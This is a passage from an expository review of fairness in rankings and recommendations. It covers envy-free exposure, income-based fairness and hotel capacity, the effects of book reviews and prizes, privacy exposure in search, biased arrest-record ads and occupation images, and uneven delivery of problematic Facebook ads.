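| Job seeker 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total relevance | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Each job seeker looks only at the top place, so there are two units of exposure to share. Exposure in proportion to relevance gives 1.3 units to Job 1 and 0.7 to Job 2. The site then divides each job's exposure between the job seekers in the way that is most useful to them. Moving a unit of exposure from Job 1 to Job 2 reduces usefulness by 0.5 for the first job seeker and only 0.1 for the second, so Job 2 gets all of its exposure from the second. Its impact is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28.

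If the site picked the top job at random, Job 2 would have an impact of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35, so a policy meant to protect Job 2 has left it worse off than random selection would. Job 2 would also do better with Job 1's places, which would give it an impact of 1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42, so in fair-division terms Job 2 envies Job 1.

Job 2's lower relevance reduces both its exposure and the impact of each unit of exposure. Job 2 is 54 percent as relevant as Job 1, but it therefore has only 29 percent as much impact.

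Saito and Joachims prove that this can get much worse in larger markets. In the market they construct, with n users and n items, the least relevant item gets at most 4n/(n + 1)² of the impact it would have under random ranking, or about 4 percent when n = 100. The bound holds for every policy that makes exposure proportional to relevance, so choosing a different audience for the item could not avoid it. This is a worst case, and the loss in a real market may be much smaller.

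They instead choose the rankings that maximise the product of all the items' impacts, a quantity economists call Nash social welfare. A single item with no impact makes the whole product zero, so the method gives every item some impact whenever possible. In the example, it shows Job 1 to the first job seeker and Job 2 to the second.

| Policy | Impact of Job 1 | Impact of Job 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
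| Most relevant job first | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Largest product of impacts | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Random | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Now neither job would do better with the other's places in the rankings, and both do better than under random ranking. The total, which is also how useful the results are to job seekers, falls slightly. Both guarantees are exact when only the top place counts. For longer lists, they hold approximately if each item has enough close substitutes.

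In simulations with 100 users and 50 items, Saito and Joachims varied how strongly users agreed on which items were best. At the most extreme setting, 40 percent of items had at least 10 percent less impact under proportional exposure than under random ranking. That share was 80 percent when items were sorted by relevance and practically zero under the new method. The new method's results were less useful to users in such markets, so they also tested a compromise that gives more weight to relevant items. It reduced envy by over 40 percent compared with proportional exposure, while making results at most about 4 percent less useful. On a real data set of labelled web pages, the compromise was slightly more useful to users than proportional exposure but left more envy.

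Saito and Joachims prove that if every view were worth the same regardless of who was looking, as the fourth premise assumes, freedom from envy would mean equal exposure. But their work keeps the rest of the argument. Relevance is never negative, so an extra view can be worthless but never harmful, and the comparison with random ranking treats a ranking as unfair to an item only when the item gets too little.

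### Income and providers' different aims

*Beyond Exposure* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces exposure with income, meaning any measurable gain to the provider, such as orders or revenue. An item's income at a given moment is its exposure multiplied by its income per unit of exposure, which can change with time, place or market conditions. The paper calls a series of rankings fair if each item's accumulated income is proportional to its relevance, and measures unfairness with squared differences between pairs of items.

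The two news agencies' articles are equally relevant and get equal exposure, so the corresponding exposure metric gives a perfect score of zero. But with a unit income of 1 at first and 0.5 later, the agencies earn 0.8 and 0.7, and the income metric gives 0.01 if both articles have a relevance of 1.

The functions that the paper's subtitle calls "non-linear" are non-linear only over time. At any one moment, twice the exposure brings twice the income, and income per unit of exposure cannot be negative. The method can represent a restaurant that gains more from a recommendation at noon than at four o'clock, but not one that is already full at noon. In simulations calibrated with advertising and shopping logs, the algorithm that Li, Yang and colleagues designed for this goal distributed income more fairly than adapted versions of existing methods, with competitive ranking quality.

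Providers may also want different things from the same view. A well-known brand may care only about sales, while a new one also wants people to learn that it exists. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, give each provider its own value for a view and for a sale. The expected gain from one unit of exposure is then

(probability of a sale × value of a sale) + value of a view.

Say a sale is worth 10 to both brands, and a view is worth 1 to the new brand and nothing to the established one. Exposure to a casual browser, who buys 10 percent of the time, is worth 2 to the new brand and 1 to the established one. Exposure to a keen shopper, who buys half the time, is worth 6 to the new brand and 5 to the established one. The new brand gets twice as much as the established one from the casual browser but only a fifth more from the keen shopper. Compared with giving both brands equal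 exposure to each kind of user, a site can therefore help both by showing the new brand to more casual browsers and the established one to more keen shoppers.

Each provider also has a target gain, and the ranking is fair if all providers reach the same fraction of their targets. Tu and colleagues suggest setting these numbers from prices, production costs or the fee a provider would pay for promotion, but willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. Providers would also have a reason to misstate how much a view is worth to them. Two identical firms with the same target would normally share the exposure equally. If one claims that a view is worth half as much to it, the site must give it two thirds of the exposure to equalise the stated gains.

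### When attention exceeds capacity

In all these models, each additional view brings the same benefit, however many came before it. This cannot be right for a business that can run out of what it sells. If two equally good hotels, one with 10 free rooms and one with 40, each get 200 views and one view in ten leads to a booking request, both receive 20 requests. The first hotel fills up and turns ten people away, while the second still has 20 free rooms.

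If the site moves 100 views from the small hotel to the large one, the small hotel still fills all its rooms and the large one fills 30. Ten more people get a room, and nobody is worse off. A rule requiring equal exposure would forbid this change. A guaranteed minimum of 100 views would allow it, but the site would have to consider the hotel's capacity when setting that minimum.

Research on this kind of scarcity is sparse and has mostly started from the user's side. *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems*, by Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis, lists tickets, hotel rooms, medical appointments and course places among the items that users compete for. It describes one approach that compensates users who missed the items they preferred, and another, the EQUALI system, that uses past allocations to share scarce items more fairly among consumers and providers.

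Surplus attention can also burden the provider. The small hotel must answer ten requests it cannot accept. An employer with one vacancy and five hundred applications has to sort through them, and nearly all the applicants have spent time on a job they will not get. The third premise fails mildly in these cases, since past some point more exposure takes effort and brings nothing. The extra sales in Seputis and colleagues' simulations with limited stock suggest that platforms have their own reasons to account for capacity.

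### What publicity does to books

Studies of book reviews and literary prizes give more direct evidence on whether attention helps. They are about publicity rather than ranking position, but they measure what happened to books after many more people heard of them.

Sorensen and Rasmussen (2004), in *Is Any Publicity Good Publicity?*, found that even a bad review in the *New York Times* increased a novel's sales. Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen (2010), in *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity*, later found an exception, using weekly American sales of 244 hardcover novels that the newspaper reviewed between 2001 and 2003. They classified a review as negative if fewer than half of its opinionated sentences were favourable, and looked for a jump in each book's sales after the review. Comparing each book with its own earlier sales avoids the objection that the newspaper picks books that would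 sell anyway.

| Author's earlier books | Effect of a positive review on sales | Effect of a negative review on sales |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | +41% | +45% |
| Two to nine | +32% | +15% (not significant) |
| Ten or more | +52% | about −15% |

The two most interesting results are each weakly supported on their own. The gain for new authors is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the loss for established authors, which is based on 23 books, is not significant even at that level. The difference between the two is better supported (p < 0.05).

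Berger and colleagues separate two effects of a book review. It tells people that the book exists and what a critic thought of it. Readers already know about a new novel by a famous author, so only the opinion matters. For an unknown author, the news that the book exists can outweigh the bad opinion, especially once readers have forgotten what the critic said.

Two experiments support this account. In the first, 252 people read a good or a bad review of either a forthcoming John Grisham thriller or an invented book. When asked straight away, people were less willing to buy either book after a bad review than after a good one. After a delay, this difference remained for Grisham's book but disappeared for the unknown one. In the second, with 137 people, those who read a bad review of the Grisham book were less willing to buy it than those who read no review. A bad review made people more willing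 to buy the unknown book, though this result again fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06).

The second premise holds up surprisingly well for unknown providers, who can benefit even from hostile attention. This supports the concern in fairness research about small firms and new musicians whom nobody sees. It also contradicts the fourth premise, because a view is worth more to some providers than to others. However, the sales data end four weeks after the review, so they do not show how a bad review affects a writer's later career.

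Prizes are a clearer case because the publicity is favourable. According to Chicago Booth Review (2014), the sociologists Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey compared 32 pairs of books on the reader site Goodreads. One book in each pair had won a major award such as the Booker Prize, and the other had only been nominated. The newspaper Dawn reported that the winners' average ratings fell by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale over the next two years, while the other books' ratings held steady.

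Kovács and Sharkey then used readers' ratings of other books in the same genre to predict how much those readers would like each title. Before the award, the predictions were the same for future winners and losers. Afterwards they were lower for the winners, so the prize had attracted people who did not usually enjoy that kind of book. A backlash against popularity also contributed to the negative effect of winning, which disappeared once Kovács and Sharkey accounted for both causes.

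The best causal evidence comes from Lagios and Méon's *Experts, Information, Reviews, and Coordination* (2021), a study of 220 books nominated between 2004 and 2018 for the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize. They used the jury's votes to estimate the effect of narrowly winning rather than narrowly losing. The prize increased sales by about 350 percent, or 260,000 copies, though the effect was indistinguishable from zero for books that were already selling best. It also made an Amazon review about 14 percentage points more likely to be negative, a difference that did not appear in reviews written before the award.

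One explanation is that a prize raises expectations too high. Lagios and Méon tested this with a sister prize, which some 2,000 secondary school students award from the same list of books. The students' prize also increased sales but did not affect the tone of reviews. They concluded that the Goncourt jury's taste differs from the public's, and that readers who follow the jury buy books that do not suit them. The main sample included only 15 Goncourt winners, so the exact figures are uncertain.

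The same pattern can occur when publishers promote books by giving away free copies. Kai Zhu, Qiaoni Shi and Shrabastee Banerjee studied these giveaways on Goodreads. According to Bocconi University's summary of the study, the books got more reviews but lower ratings, and many of the one-star and two-star reviews came from readers who were a poor match for the book.

Prizewinners may still have been better off with the prize, since 260,000 extra sales probably outweigh some bad reviews. But the studies show that a larger audience can lower an item's measured quality without any change in the item. On a platform that ranks by ratings, this could harm the people a fairness rule is meant to help. If the platform gives a little-known musician more exposure by playing their songs to listeners with other tastes, the resulting low ratings may reduce the musician's estimated relevance and, later,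 their exposure. A method that tries to choose suitable listeners, as FairRec does, carries less of this risk than one that only equalises total exposure.

### The case for measuring exposure anyway

Researchers have practical reasons to keep using exposure. A platform decides where an item appears, but not what customers buy or whom employers hire. Even Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking system directly controls exposure rather than income. An auditor can collect rankings and estimate exposure from them, although the estimate relies on an uncertain model of how people browse. To audit impact, the auditor would also need sales or hiring records, many of which the platform does not hold.

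The alternatives do not yet have that kind of evidence. Saito and Joachims, Li and Yang's group, and Tu's group tested their methods in simulations or on data from which they had to construct the benefits. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, who want the field to study real effects, admit that standard data sets such as MovieLens do not record how an item's value changes over time. A site that equalises estimated benefits may be less fair than one that equalises exposure if the estimates are wrong.

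There is also a moral argument against equalising orders instead of exposure, which would hold even with perfect data. Consider two equally relevant restaurants, one of which turns 20 percent of its views into orders and the other 10 percent. To equalise orders, the site must give the second restaurant two thirds of the exposure. If customers avoid it because of the owner's ethnicity, this seems a reasonable remedy. If they avoid it because the owner charges too much, the site is taking customers from a better-run competitor. The sales figures are the same in both cases. A rule based on exposure would show both restaurants equally and leave each to turn its views into orders, which is fairer when the cause is high prices and less fair when it is prejudice.

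On this view, exposure is an opportunity that a platform can owe people regardless of what they later make of it. Many of the people Kaya and Bogers interviewed thought about hiring this way. A candidate whom a recruiter notices has had a chance, even if the interview goes badly. This defence does not assume that all exposure is equally valuable or that more is always better.

Treating all attention as beneficial assumes that the person wants the opportunity it brings, or is at least free to turn it down. That is a fair assumption about someone who uploads a CV or lists a room, because they have asked people to look. It is much less safe for the subjects of search results and recommendations, who may lose privacy or be harmed by a stereotype because of an item somebody else supplied.

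## When attention harms the people shown

Suppose a nurse writes on Twitter about her depression and is happy for her few dozen followers to read the post. A journalist looking for a case study searches for "depression", finds her post at the top of the results and contacts her. The post was already public, but the search engine showed it to someone she didn't write it for. In the formula for benefit, the value v of this exposure is negative for her, so more of it makes her worse off.

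Other people want to be found but are harmed by what appears beside their name. Search results can also stereotype a whole group. Showing the nurse's post less often would help her, but lower exposure would do little for a person whose name appears next to a false hint of a crime, and it could make things worse for a group that is already hard to find.

### Posts that come up for sensitive searches

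Biega, Ghazimatin and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Un-Rank*, call the nurse's problem search exposure. They define a user's exposure set as all queries that return at least one of the user's posts in the top k results, together with the post and its rank. If k is 10 and the nurse's posts rank first for "depression", third for "night shift" and 40th for "sleep", her exposure set contains "depression" and "night shift" but not "sleep".

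Building an exposure set reverses an ordinary search. It starts from a post and finds the queries that bring it up. Nobody can try every possible query, so Biega and colleagues considered only single words and pairs of words that occur in at least one post. Their sample of 51,550 Twitter profiles, with 5.5 million posts from 2009, still produced about 45 million queries. Computing everyone's exposure set took ten hours on a machine with 48 processors.

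A warning that appears before someone posts has to be much faster, so they found a way to rule out many queries at once. For example, the post "planting the garden today" is not among the top results for "garden", because enough shorter posts match that word better. Adding a word to the query that the post does not contain, such as "party", cannot lift it above those posts. The algorithm can therefore skip every pair of "garden" and a word missing from the post. Shortcuts like this cut the average time per post from 8.6 minutes to 2.24 seconds.

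More than 35,000 of the users each appeared in the results for more than 100 queries, and a few appeared for millions. About 6 percent appeared for none. These figures are a poor measure of how many people were in danger, because most of the queries were noise, such as "forget toast" or "heavyweight ladder". The largest exposure set, with almost four million queries, belonged to an account that only posted the titles of songs on the radio. The posts also competed only with others in the sample, and many would have dropped out of the top results if they had competed with all of Twitter.

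### Which queries people mind

Because nobody will read thousands of queries, Biega and colleagues trained a model to rank the most troubling ones first. They had no direct record of which queries users minded, so they combined two indirect signals: whether the user had later deleted the matching post, and how much more common the query's words were on Whisper, an app for anonymous posting, than on Twitter. Deletion alone would have been misleading because people also delete posts to correct typos.

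The model predicts sensitivity from features such as the query's topic, how rare it is and how much it differs from the user's usual vocabulary. For example, someone who posts almost entirely about work might be surprised to be the top result for "funny cats".

To test the model, Biega and colleagues took 50 queries from each of 100 exposure sets and asked three paid judges per query whether they would feel concerned if one of their own posts came up for it. On average, 64 percent of the model's top five queries in each set troubled at least one judge. When the queries were sorted by how high the post ranked in the results, the figure was only 46 percent, so a prominent position is a poor guide to harm. When they were sorted by rarity, it was 55 percent.

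Of all 5,000 queries, 46 percent troubled at least one judge, but this is not an estimate of how common harmful exposure is, because half of the sets were the ones the model rated most sensitive. *Enhancing Privacy and Fairness in Search Systems* (Biega, 2018), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports that the instructions also asked judges to try to answer "yes" to at least 10 to 12 of the 50 queries. They answered "yes" to 13 on average, so the 46 percent may largely reflect the instructions. The comparison between sorting methods is more reliable because the same instructions applied to all of them.

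Judges in a second survey also saw the post behind each query, which raised some ratings and lowered others. Some alarming word pairs led to harmless posts, and some innocent-looking ones led to posts that the judges would not have wanted strangers to find.

Even a meaningless string can be dangerous if it identifies someone. Biega describes a case from April 2018 in which hackers reportedly collected data on around 2 billion Facebook users by entering lists of email addresses and phone numbers into the site's search engine, which returned the owners' profiles. Because such strings can identify people, the 2017 study kept numbers and web addresses when it generated exposure sets, though it left them out of the test with judges.

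### Searching backwards for longer queries

The 2017 method handles only very short queries and one kind of keyword search. In *Exposing Query Identification for Search Transparency*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) instead use the document as a query to search a collection of queries. Reversing a search engine like this misses many exposing queries and returns others that do not expose the document. A query can closely resemble a document without retrieving it, because other documents may match even better. Li, Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural model on examples of which queries had retrieved which documents.

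They also needed a score for the resulting list. Two people matter here: the document's owner, who reads down the list of queries, and the searcher, who reads down the results for one of them. The score is

Σ (chance that the owner reads query q × chance that a searcher sees the document for q),

divided by the same sum for the best possible list. Say a document ranks first for one query and third for another. If the owner continues from each query to the next with probability 0.9, and the searcher continues from each result to the next with probability 0.5, the best list has a sum of 1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 1.225. A list with only the second query has a sum of 0.25 and scores 0.20.

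With these settings, a reversed neural search engine scored 0.69 on a large collection of text passages. The trained model scored 0.83, and 0.88 with more training data. This is good enough to show people many of the searches that lead to them, but the method does not rank queries by how much someone might mind being found through them. It also relies on a collection of queries, and if these come from past searches, it will miss any sensitive query that nobody has made yet.

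### Relevance as merit and as risk

A year after the study of search exposure, its lead author, Biega, also led the work on equity of attention, which treats exposure as a good to share in proportion to relevance. In a thesis that includes both, Biega connects them through the search query, which determines the context in which people see someone and therefore whether the exposure is welcome. A job seeker wants recruiters to find them but may not want to appear in a search about a disease.

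The v in the benefit formula must then depend on both the query and the viewer. Suppose the nurse gains 1 from each view by an employer looking for a nurse and loses 3 from each view by someone searching for "depression". With 100 views of each kind, she has 200 units of exposure and a benefit of −200. A method that adds up exposure across queries would treat the unwanted views as making up for any views she missed from employers.

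Attention can do more harm to people who are more relevant to a search. In *R-Susceptibility*, a 2016 paper, Biega, Gummadi and colleagues imagine a drug company that wants to advertise to the million Facebook users most likely to be depressed. They measure a person's risk by how high that person ranks when the company sorts everyone by how relevant their posts are to depression. If applied to a search for "depression", equity of attention would give the most exposure to the people most at risk, because it allocates exposure in proportion to relevance.

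The thesis does not merge the two methods into one measure of fairness. A site that wanted to use both would first have to decide which searches its users welcome.

### A hint of arrest beside a name

In Wu and colleagues' example of advertisements for arrest records, the people searched for may well want others to look them up. In autumn 2012, searches on Google and the Reuters news site for 2,184 full names of real people brought up many advertisements for Instant Checkmate, which sells background reports. Some advertisements were neutral, while others suggested that the person had a criminal or arrest record. The first names were ones that American parents give mainly to Black or mainly to white children.

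| Site | Advertisements beside mainly Black names | Suggesting a record | Advertisements beside mainly white names | Suggesting a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 488 | 60% | 638 | 48% |
| Google | 366 | 92% | 66 | 80% |

Both differences are statistically significant. Some advertisements suggested an arrest even though the company had no arrest record under that name.

A measure based on position would miss this harm. If an employer searches for an applicant and the applicant's own web page comes first, the page has the highest possible exposure. The applicant may still be rejected because of the advertisement beside it, and each further search for the name shows the advertisement to someone else.

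The cause of the difference remained unclear. Instant Checkmate could give Google several texts for the same name, and Google's system learned to show the one that attracted the most clicks. Instant Checkmate might have supplied harsher texts for Black names, or people might have clicked on harsher texts more often when they appeared with those names. Instant Checkmate said that it assigned texts by surname, not first name. If that is true, it is more likely that Google's system learned the prejudice from users' clicks.

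One proposed remedy is to measure the difference between groups and make an advertisement less likely to win a slot when the difference is too large. On Reuters, 40 percent of the advertisements beside Black names were neutral, compared with 52 percent beside white names. The ratio of these shares is 0.77, just below the 0.8 threshold that American regulators use as a warning sign of employment discrimination. But the ratio would also reach 0.8 if the share of arrest advertisements beside white names rose from 48 to 50 percent, which would harm more white people without helping any Black people. This problem has to be addressed in any rule of burden parity, which requires equal rates of unwanted contact.

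Equality between groups is the wrong goal for false claims, because nobody should be subjected to them. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Instant Checkmate and a related company, TruthFinder, of telling customers that people had criminal or arrest records when they had only traffic tickets or no record at all. The companies agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle these and other charges, according to the FTC case page. The allegations about traffic tickets concerned marketing emails and notifications, so they do not show how many of the 2012 advertisements were false.

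### Occupations in image search

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared the top 100 Google image results for 45 occupations in July 2013 with American employment statistics. Its model predicted that women would appear in about 45 percent of the images for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men (95 percent confidence interval 39 to 48). The gap was much larger for chief executives. Women made up 27 percent of chief executives in the United States but only 11 percent of those in the images, according to Langston (2015), writing for the University of Washington.

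Kay and colleagues also found some evidence that the images exaggerated existing imbalances, though it just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). In mostly male occupations, this exaggeration and the general shortage of women both reduced women's share of the images, while in mostly female ones the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The images also differed in how they portrayed people. Many pictures of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures of women who almost certainly did not do the job. Across occupations, raters found people of the gender less common in each job slightly less professional-looking and slightly more inappropriate. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the raters' own prejudices may explain part of this.

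In another experiment, people chose one of eight images to illustrate an occupation in a business presentation. They tended to pick someone of the gender they associated with the job, even after the researchers controlled for how professional or attractive the people in the images looked. A search engine that learns from clicks could therefore reinforce the imbalance even if everyone was happy with the results.

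To find out whether the images affect beliefs, Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various occupations. Two weeks later they showed them search results with an altered gender balance and asked again. The results accounted for about 7 percent of the new estimate. Someone who first guessed 20 percent and then saw a page with 70 percent women would raise their estimate by three or four percentage points. The effect is small, and the experiment does not show that it lasts, because people gave the second estimate straight after seeing the images, although they do see such images repeatedly in everyday life.

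Later audits have found similar gaps, though some use a different baseline. *Finding the white male* (2024) reports that women made up less than half of the people in Google image results for national legislatures. Most legislatures have more men than women, so women would usually be in the minority even if the images matched the membership. The comparison with employment statistics is better evidence that search results add to an existing imbalance.

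Image generators can have the same fault. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) used Finnish employment statistics to group occupations, then generated pictures of them. Only 3 percent of DALL·E 3's images for gender-balanced occupations showed women, compared with 48 percent of Ideogram's. The people in these pictures don't exist, so no individual has lost privacy or a place in a ranking. Any harm would come from how the images shape what viewers expect of women and men.

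### Rarely shown and mostly shown badly

A group can have too little exposure and too much harmful exposure at the same time. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (Kirk, Birhane and colleagues, 2022) describes this in the text collections that researchers use to train language systems. It calls the absence of a group hypo-visibility and an excess of negative portrayals hyper-visibility. Each makes the other worse when a group appears rarely and most of its appearances are demeaning, because little else corrects the impression.

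In the example of the female construction workers, a page of 100 images might include four of women, three of them caricatures. The table compares this page with three altered versions.

| Page | Women shown | Caricatures | Realistic portrayals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| No women | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More women, same mixture | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| More women, no caricatures | 20 | 0 | 20 |

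A metric that counts women's exposure gives the same score to the last two pages, though one has 15 caricatures and the other has none. A filter that only minimises caricatures would accept a page that shows no women. An evaluator has to count realistic and demeaning portrayals separately, which requires someone to judge each picture.

In other cases, the search term already names the group. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (Makhortykh et al., 2021) summarises work by Noble, who found racist and misogynistic portrayals in Google's results for queries such as "black girls". Most of those results may show Black girls or women, so a group-exposure metric could show no shortage even though the problem is how they are portrayed.

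### Removing a result from searches for a name

European law gives people some power to reduce their own exposure. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a Spanish man whose name still brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to recover debts. The court held that people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. This is the best-known form of the "right to be forgotten". The newspaper could keep the notices online.

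The ruling can reduce a page's target exposure to zero for one query and leave it unchanged for others, so someone searching for old property auctions could still find the notices. Li and colleagues suggest that people could use the right more precisely if they knew which queries exposed them. However, the ruling concerned searches for a person's name, so it would not help the nurse, whose post comes up for "depression". She could delete the post herself.

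Cases are harder when the searcher also has a good reason to know. For example, a surgeon who was disciplined by a medical board ten years ago and has since retrained might want the report to disappear from searches for their name, while a patient deciding whether to have an operation would want to read it. The court said that the person's rights normally outweigh the public's interest in finding the information, but that a role in public life can reverse this. It left open how to treat many people in between, such as the surgeon.

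The surgeon can also explain to the search company why it should remove the link, and appeal to a regulator or a court if the company refuses, but the patient does not know there is anything to argue about. Click-based measures of service quality would not record the patient's loss either, because nobody can click on a missing link.

### Hiding people to protect them

TikTok went further by limiting people's exposure without a request from them. In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik reported that the company had told moderators to restrict the reach of videos by users they thought vulnerable to bullying. The guidelines listed facial disfigurement, autism and Down syndrome as examples. TikTok showed some videos only in the user's own country and kept others out of its main recommendation feed once they reached a certain number of views. The company said it had meant this as a temporary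 response to bullying and that the approach had been wrong.

Limiting reach can reduce the amount of abuse a person gets. If one viewer in 500 writes something cruel, a video with 100,000 viewers gets 200 cruel comments and one with 10,000 viewers gets 20. But the user also loses 90 percent of the audience, including people who would have enjoyed the video and other disabled people who might have been glad to find it. The remaining viewers are just as likely to be cruel as before. The policy penalizes the person at risk of bullying, while the bullies can still comment on other videos.

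The policy also treated disability as a sign that attention was unwanted. A disabled comedian who wants a large audience would get less exposure than an equally popular comedian without a disability, and a fairness audit would rightly report under-exposure. Moderators had to guess from a video who was autistic, so they could restrict people who were not.

### Deciding that attention is unwanted

Biega and colleagues' model could lead to the same mistake if a platform used it to hide posts automatically. Many of the top queries in their published examples contain the words "gay", "lesbian" or "queer". Some people would be alarmed to appear in searches for these words, while others use them so that people like them can find their posts. A warning lets users decide for themselves, but automatic removal would make gay people harder to find without asking them. Kirk and colleagues similarly warn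 that when developers delete every text containing a supposedly offensive word, they can also remove a community's discussions of sexual health.

They favour letting the people who suffer a harm define it, because others may not recognise it. In one study they cite, men and political conservatives found hateful material less disturbing than women and liberals did. Such differences are also a reason to be careful with paid judges, who have to imagine how a stranger would feel about a post.

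This principle works well for the nurse. She knows who might read the post and how it could harm her, and a journalist can find another case study. She should be able to stay visible to employers without appearing in searches for "depression". The surgeon's wishes cannot decide the matter in the same way, because a patient may come to harm without the information. Someone independent of both the surgeon and the search company should make that decision. A person wrongly linked to an arrest should not have to ask, because the advertiser is responsible for checking the claim before publishing it.

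Stereotypes are harder still, because no woman can decide for all women how a search engine should portray construction workers. Some might want the results to match the workforce, so that people can see how few women work in the trade. Others might prefer equal numbers of women and men, hoping that more girls will consider it. Kay and colleagues set out both options without choosing between them. Munson, a co-author, told the University of Washington (2015) that designers may reach different conclusions but should at least make a conscious choice. Designers could ask women in the trade first, and would probably find more agreement about removing the caricatures than about the right number of women.

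## When harmful material reaches some groups of users more than others

Exposure can also harm users. A job seeker who sees an advertisement for a fake job may hand over her bank details, while the scammer, who is the provider here, gains from every view. The relevant questions in such a case are how many people see the scam and whether some groups of users see more of it than others, not whether providers are treated equally.

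### Three months of Facebook advertisements

*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) measured this directly. The researchers enrolled 184 users, who installed a browser extension that recorded the advertisements in their news feeds for three months each, between November 2021 and September 2022. The results cover the 132 active participants, who each contributed at least 30 advertisements. The researchers and two trained students classified 32,587 advertisements by hand. Participants also took monthly surveys about advertisements they had seen.

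| Category | Examples | Share of advertisements | Disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially prohibited | Unsafe diet supplements, weapons | 0.8% | 50% |
| Deceptive | Guaranteed monthly income | 1.8% | 49% |
| Clickbait | Celebrity gossip, incomplete offers | 3.9% | 49% |
| Sensitive | Loans, gambling, weight loss | 6.9% | 44% |
| Opportunity | Jobs, degrees, homes | 7.5% | 32% |
| Healthcare | Medical devices, gym equipment | 11.9% | 31% |
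| Neutral | Everyday products, local events | 68.5% | 29% |

Ali and colleagues call the top four categories problematic because participants disliked them significantly more than neutral advertisements. Dislike is a rough guide to harm, since participants also disliked 29 percent of the neutral ones, and the overall difference between categories is small (Cohen's ω = 0.15). The sensitive category is especially mixed and includes both savings accounts and very high-interest loans.

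Problematic advertisements made up 10 percent of what the median participant saw, but more than three times that share for some participants. Deceptive advertisements were the most concentrated. 80 percent of their views went to 36 people, whereas the same share of neutral views was spread over 60 people.

Ali and colleagues then used regression to compare demographic groups while holding the other recorded characteristics constant. The reference group was white, non-Hispanic men born in 1980 or later without a college degree, for whom problematic advertisements made up 12 percent of the total. For otherwise similar people born before 1980, the share was 5.1 percentage points higher. Clickbait made up 1.2 percent of what the reference group saw, and its share was 1.3 percentage points higher for Black participants, or roughly double.

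### Separating the advertiser's choices from Facebook's

Two decisions determine who sees an advertisement on Facebook. In targeting, the advertiser chooses who is eligible to see it, for example women over 40 in Ohio. In delivery, Facebook then chooses which of those people see it. Older people could therefore see more clickbait because advertisers aim it at them, because Facebook sends it to them, or both.

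Facebook explains to users why they are seeing each advertisement, and Ali and colleagues used these explanations to work out the advertisers' targeting settings. For 22 percent of problematic advertisements, the advertiser had kept the default setting, which makes all 267 million adult users in the United States eligible. If these advertisements still go disproportionately to older people, the advertiser's targeting cannot be the reason.

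The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The last column compares shares among untargeted advertisements only.

| Group | Type of advertisement | All advertisements | Untargeted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born before 1980 | All problematic | +5.1 (2 to 8) | +7.7 (2 to 13) |
| Born before 1980 | Clickbait | +1.7 (1 to 3) | +4.1 (2 to 6) |
| Born before 1980 | Deceptive | +1.1 (0 to 2) | +1.1 (0 to 2) |
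| Black | Clickbait | +1.3 (0 to 2) | +1.1 (−2 to 4) |
| Hispanic | Deceptive | +0.5 (−1 to 2) | +2.8 (1 to 5) |
| Women | All problematic | −6.4 (−9 to −4) | −5.9 (−11 to −1) |

The results for age are the strongest. The age difference persists without targeting, so delivery must contribute to it. Advertisers also contribute, because they included older people in the target audience more often for clickbait and deceptive advertisements than for neutral ones. Women's lower share mostly reflects financial advertisements, so men saw more advertisements for dubious loans but possibly also more for useful financial products.

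The results for race and ethnicity are less certain. Ali and colleagues conclude that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them. But the estimate barely changes without targeting, from 1.3 to 1.1 points, and loses statistical significance because the interval is much wider. The data therefore cannot rule out a role for delivery. The result for Hispanic participants rests on 16 people. It is also one of 36 comparisons in the untargeted analysis, which has no correction for multiple testing. About two would be significant by chance if there were no real differences.

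Facebook may show older people more clickbait because of ad prices rather than because its algorithm predicts that they like it. Facebook sells each ad slot by auction, so if shoe and phone companies bid heavily for young users, clickbait may end up in the cheaper slots shown to older ones. Ali and colleagues could not test this because they had no data on budgets. They also recorded only desktop browsing.

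Once a problematic advertisement gets past moderation, Facebook tries to show it to the people most likely to respond, as it does with any other advertisement. Ali and colleagues' main recommendation is that platforms limit this optimisation as well as improve moderation, which would apply whatever the cause of the uneven exposure.

### Missing out on jobs and education

Delivery can also keep useful advertisements from people. Auditors test this by buying two similar advertisements, such as ones for two jobs with the same requirements, and running them at the same time with the same budget and audience. If women make up 60 percent of the people who see one and 40 percent of those who see the other, the difference cannot be explained by the advertiser's targeting, the time of day or the number of women online, because these affect both advertisements alike.

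Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) review audits of ad delivery in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The earliest found that Facebook's ad delivery was skewed by gender and race even when the audience was balanced. Later audits of job and education advertisements found skews that may violate anti-discrimination law.

The 2025 study also included advertisements for two universities, shown to audiences drawn from equal numbers of Black and white voters in North Carolina. With ordinary delivery, the racial mix of the people who saw the advertisements was always more than 10 percentage points away from the researchers' estimate of the mix among people eligible to see them. This measure shows the size of the skew but not which group was under-represented.

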